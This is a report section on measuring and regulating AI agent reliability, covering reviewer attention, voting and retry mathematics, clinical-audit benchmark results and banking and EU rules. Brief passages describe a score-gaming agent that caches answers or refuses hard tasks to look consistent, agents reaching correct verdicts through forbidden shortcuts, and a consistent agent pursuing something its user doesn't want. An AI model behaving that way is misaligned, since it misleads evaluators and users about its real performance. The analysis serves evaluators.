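### Autonomy and the attention of reviewers

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestion before it takes effect, so an inconsistent suggestion is annoying but not dangerous. They think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability. A customer-service agent that works alone has no reviewer. If it succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, it could be useful as an assistant but unfit to act on its own.

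The argument assumes that the reviewer is paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to describe what an agent may do and how closely people supervise it, using five levels of autonomy. At the middle level, a person approves every important action. But if the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as one level more autonomous, even if its settings require approval. A bank can test whether reviewers are paying attention by inserting wrong but harmless proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

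Reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of an agent's failures as the agent improves. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research in which people who supervise a competent automated system become slow and disengaged. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and its reviewer catches nine in ten failures, 1% of tasks go wrong, compared with 8% if the reviewer catches only two in ten.

Fewer tasks are worth reviewing when an agent is consistent. Suppose a review costs $2, an uncaught failure costs $50 and reviewers catch every failure. Reviewing a task is then worth the cost if the agent fails it more than 4% of the time. This applies to only four in ten of agent A's tasks, the ones it always fails, but to all of agent B's, because agent B fails every task more often than that.

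Risk also depends on an agent's actions, not just its autonomy. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, mainly by how easily someone can reverse them. Drafting an email is fully reversible, placing a trade that can still be cancelled is partly reversible, and sending money is irreversible. They write that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads records is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. Reading very sensitive data could change that. A company that set its requirements by autonomy alone would set stricter ones for the less risky of the two.

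### What retries and votes can fix

When nobody can check an answer, a company can run the agent three times and use the answer that at least two runs give. If the question is yes-or-no and each run is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the vote is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all three runs are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The vote is right 64.8% of the time when *p* = 0.6 but only 35.2% when *p* = 0.4, because voting strengthens whichever answer the agent gives more often. With 11 runs, the figures are about 75% and 25%.

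Over a whole benchmark, these gains and losses can cancel out. A vote of three leaves agent A at 60% and raises B to 64.8%. Agent C, which has *p* = 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.3 on the other half, drops slightly to 59.4%, because it loses more on the hard tasks than it gains on the easy ones. (If a question has many possible answers and the wrong runs scatter among them, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.)

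Voting fails when the runs share an error. Three runs of one agent have the same training, instructions and tools. If the instructions contain an outdated price, all three runs will probably use it, and adding more runs would not correct the error.

Retrying depends on how good the check is. Suppose a check accepts all good work but also accepts 20% of bad work, and the agent keeps trying until the check accepts something. The share of accepted work that is right is

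*p* / (*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.6, 88% of accepted work is right. More attempts make the check more likely to accept something, but they don't raise that share. On a hard task with *p* = 0.1, only 36% of accepted work is right, even though pass@50 is above 99%. The pass@*k* metric assumes a perfect check, and the resulting error is largest on hard tasks, where retrying seems most useful.

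Neither method can undo what a run has done. If three runs each send a payment before the votes are counted, three payments have gone out. Retries can also increase the number of harmful actions. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and one failure in ten sends money to the wrong account. With one run per task, the agent will send about four wrong payments for every 100 tasks. If it tries again after each failure, up to three runs in all, it will average 1.56 runs per task and send about six wrong payments for every 100 tasks.

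A company can avoid this by having the runs only draft the payment, then comparing or checking the drafts before sending one. If an agent has to act directly, being able to reverse its actions matters more. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, calls rollback and undo mechanisms especially critical for agents that work without a person to catch their errors.

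### Agents that agree on the wrong answer

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents repeat the same wrong answer when they audit hospital records. The full benchmark has 750 cases and 25 kinds of question. For one kind, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record and gives one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous.

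For the repeated runs, they gave five agents 148 of these cases three times each. They report pass^3 and, separately, verdict agreement, the share of cases on which all three runs gave the same verdict, right or wrong. The difference between the two is the share of cases on which the agent repeated the same mistake. The last column, an own calculation from their figures, shows how often at least two of the three runs were right, as a majority vote requires:

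| Agent | Accuracy | All three right (pass^3) | All three agree | Agree on a wrong verdict | At least two right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 79.7% | 15.5% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 77.0% | 13.5% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 59.5% | 78.4% | 18.9% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 68.9% | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 60.8% | 76.4% | 15.5% | 73.6% |

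GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with itself slightly more often than GPT-5.5, but it was right all three times less often. Someone who looked only at agreement would have preferred the agent that repeated more mistakes. (The gap in agreement is only two cases, so it says little about which agent is really steadier.)

Taking a majority vote of three runs would have tripled the cost and changed accuracy by only −1.1 to +1.4 percentage points compared with a single run. A perfect check that picked out the right verdict would have raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy from 72.7% to 82.4%, but a hospital with such a check would have little need for the agent.

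For each of these agents, between 48% and 64% of wrong verdicts came from cases on which all three runs made the same mistake (own calculation). Repeating the question would therefore have left about half of the errors hidden, but the others came from cases on which the runs disagreed. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the agents are mostly wrong in a stable way, but their further claim that repeating a question will not reveal the error is too strong.

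A hospital could use that disagreement as a warning and send the split cases to a person. These made up 20% to 31% of cases, depending on the agent, and single runs were right on 36% to 50% of them. Unanimous verdicts were right 70% to 82% of the time, which is better than an average run, but a hospital that accepted them all would still make many mistakes.

Some of these repeated mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote most of the key by majority vote, with access to the full marking criteria. Clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed with the key on 64 of 70 cases. The same three models had the fewest repeated mistakes in the table, possibly because they helped write the key.

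Different models can share an error too. In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, and the record showed no test of the fluid for infection. The right verdict was "not enough data". When 16 agents each tried the case once, 12 said "yes" and one said "no", with stated confidence of 78% to 100%. A vote among all 16 would have chosen "yes" over the right verdict by 12 to 3.

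Checking only the final answer can also miss flaws in how an agent reached it. For the benchmark, clinicians listed shortcuts that an agent must not take, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone, and a language model checked each run for them. When Chatrath and colleagues counted only correct verdicts reached without a forbidden shortcut, the 16 agents' accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the most. About one in five of its correct verdicts involved a forbidden shortcut, and a retry loop that checked only the verdict would have accepted them all.

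### When variety helps

An agent whose results vary between attempts is better for finding rare successes. Suppose two agents each solve 10% of a set of hard mathematical problems. One always solves the same 10%, and the other has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With 20 attempts per problem and a program that checks proofs, the consistent agent still solves 10% of the problems and the other solves about 88%.

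Brainstorming is the standard example of useful variety, but only the content needs to vary. A tool that suggests ten new ideas on every run is still consistent in quality if the ideas are always good. Producing good ideas on some runs and nonsense on others is unhelpful, although a person who can quickly discard the nonsense may not mind much.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that developers can often trade consistency for variety by adjusting the temperature. They see a similar conflict in training, where rewarding an agent for consistency may discourage it from exploring to find better strategies. They would let each user decide which measures to include and how to weight them. That is sensible for choosing an agent, but it also lets a seller pick the weights that make its product look best.

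### Raising the score without fixing the agent

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise an agent's reliability score without fixing the underlying faults, which would give users a false sense of security.

A developer could have agent B save its first answer to each task and repeat it from then on. Its runs would always agree, and its pass^8 would rise from about 2% to about 60%, but its answers would be no more likely to be right. If a customer's first request failed, every retry would fail too.

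The developer of agent C could instead make it refuse the hard tasks, on which it succeeds 30% of the time. Its outcome consistency, the score that Rabanser and colleagues use, would rise from 0.40 to 0.82, but its accuracy would fall from 60% to 45%. Reporting accuracy next to consistency reveals this trick but not the saved answers. An evaluator can detect saved answers by rewording the tasks or changing a detail that should change the answer.

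They also worry that companies will treat a good reliability score as enough reason to deploy an agent, when it is only one requirement. An agent can be consistent and still pursue something its user doesn't want.

### What evaluators report and what rules require

Many evaluations still treat repeated runs as optional. Chatrath and colleagues define and measure pass^*k*, but their main ranking of 16 agents uses one run per case, and adjacent agents in that ranking differ by at most 2 points. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, described in the previous section, the overall share of runs with a complete attack does not show whether the attacks recur in the same scenarios.

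In its submission to NIST, Princeton University recommends running each task several times (its own researchers use five runs) and says the field has not agreed on how to measure reliability beyond accuracy. It asks NIST to standardize repeated-run testing and specify how much reliability different uses require, following industrial safety standards, which tie the permitted failure rate to the consequences of a failure. It also advises companies to retest regularly, because providers update their models often and a newer model is not always more reliable.

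Hsu and colleagues propose including such tests in an Agent Reliability Profile, a document written for each agent. Their September 2026 working draft responds to a gap in US banking rules, since federal bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk. A profile would state how much autonomy the agent has, where it may work, which actions it may take and which controls limit it. Changing the model or adding a tool could invalidate the profile.

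The draft leaves the number of runs to each test's plan, with more runs where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences. Banks would also have to set minimum results before testing begins, and an agent that missed a safety minimum would get no profile, however good its average. The draft reports the measures separately instead of combining them into one score, which makes it harder for a strong result on one to hide a weak result on another.

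However, a profile would not always mean that anyone had run the agent. The draft has three levels of assurance. At the lowest, a bank only compiles its own documents and settings. At the second, the bank tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor tests it. A customer who wants evidence of consistency should therefore ask for at least the second level, along with the number of runs.

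Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. It does not prescribe a number of runs or a measure such as pass^*k*. Hsu and colleagues criticize the Act more generally for regulating the process around AI systems while leaving the reliability of a deployed agent unmeasured. Article 15 also seems to concern steady performance over time more than getting the same result each time on the same task. A system that scored 75% every month might satisfy it even if more than a third of its individual results changed from one run to the next.
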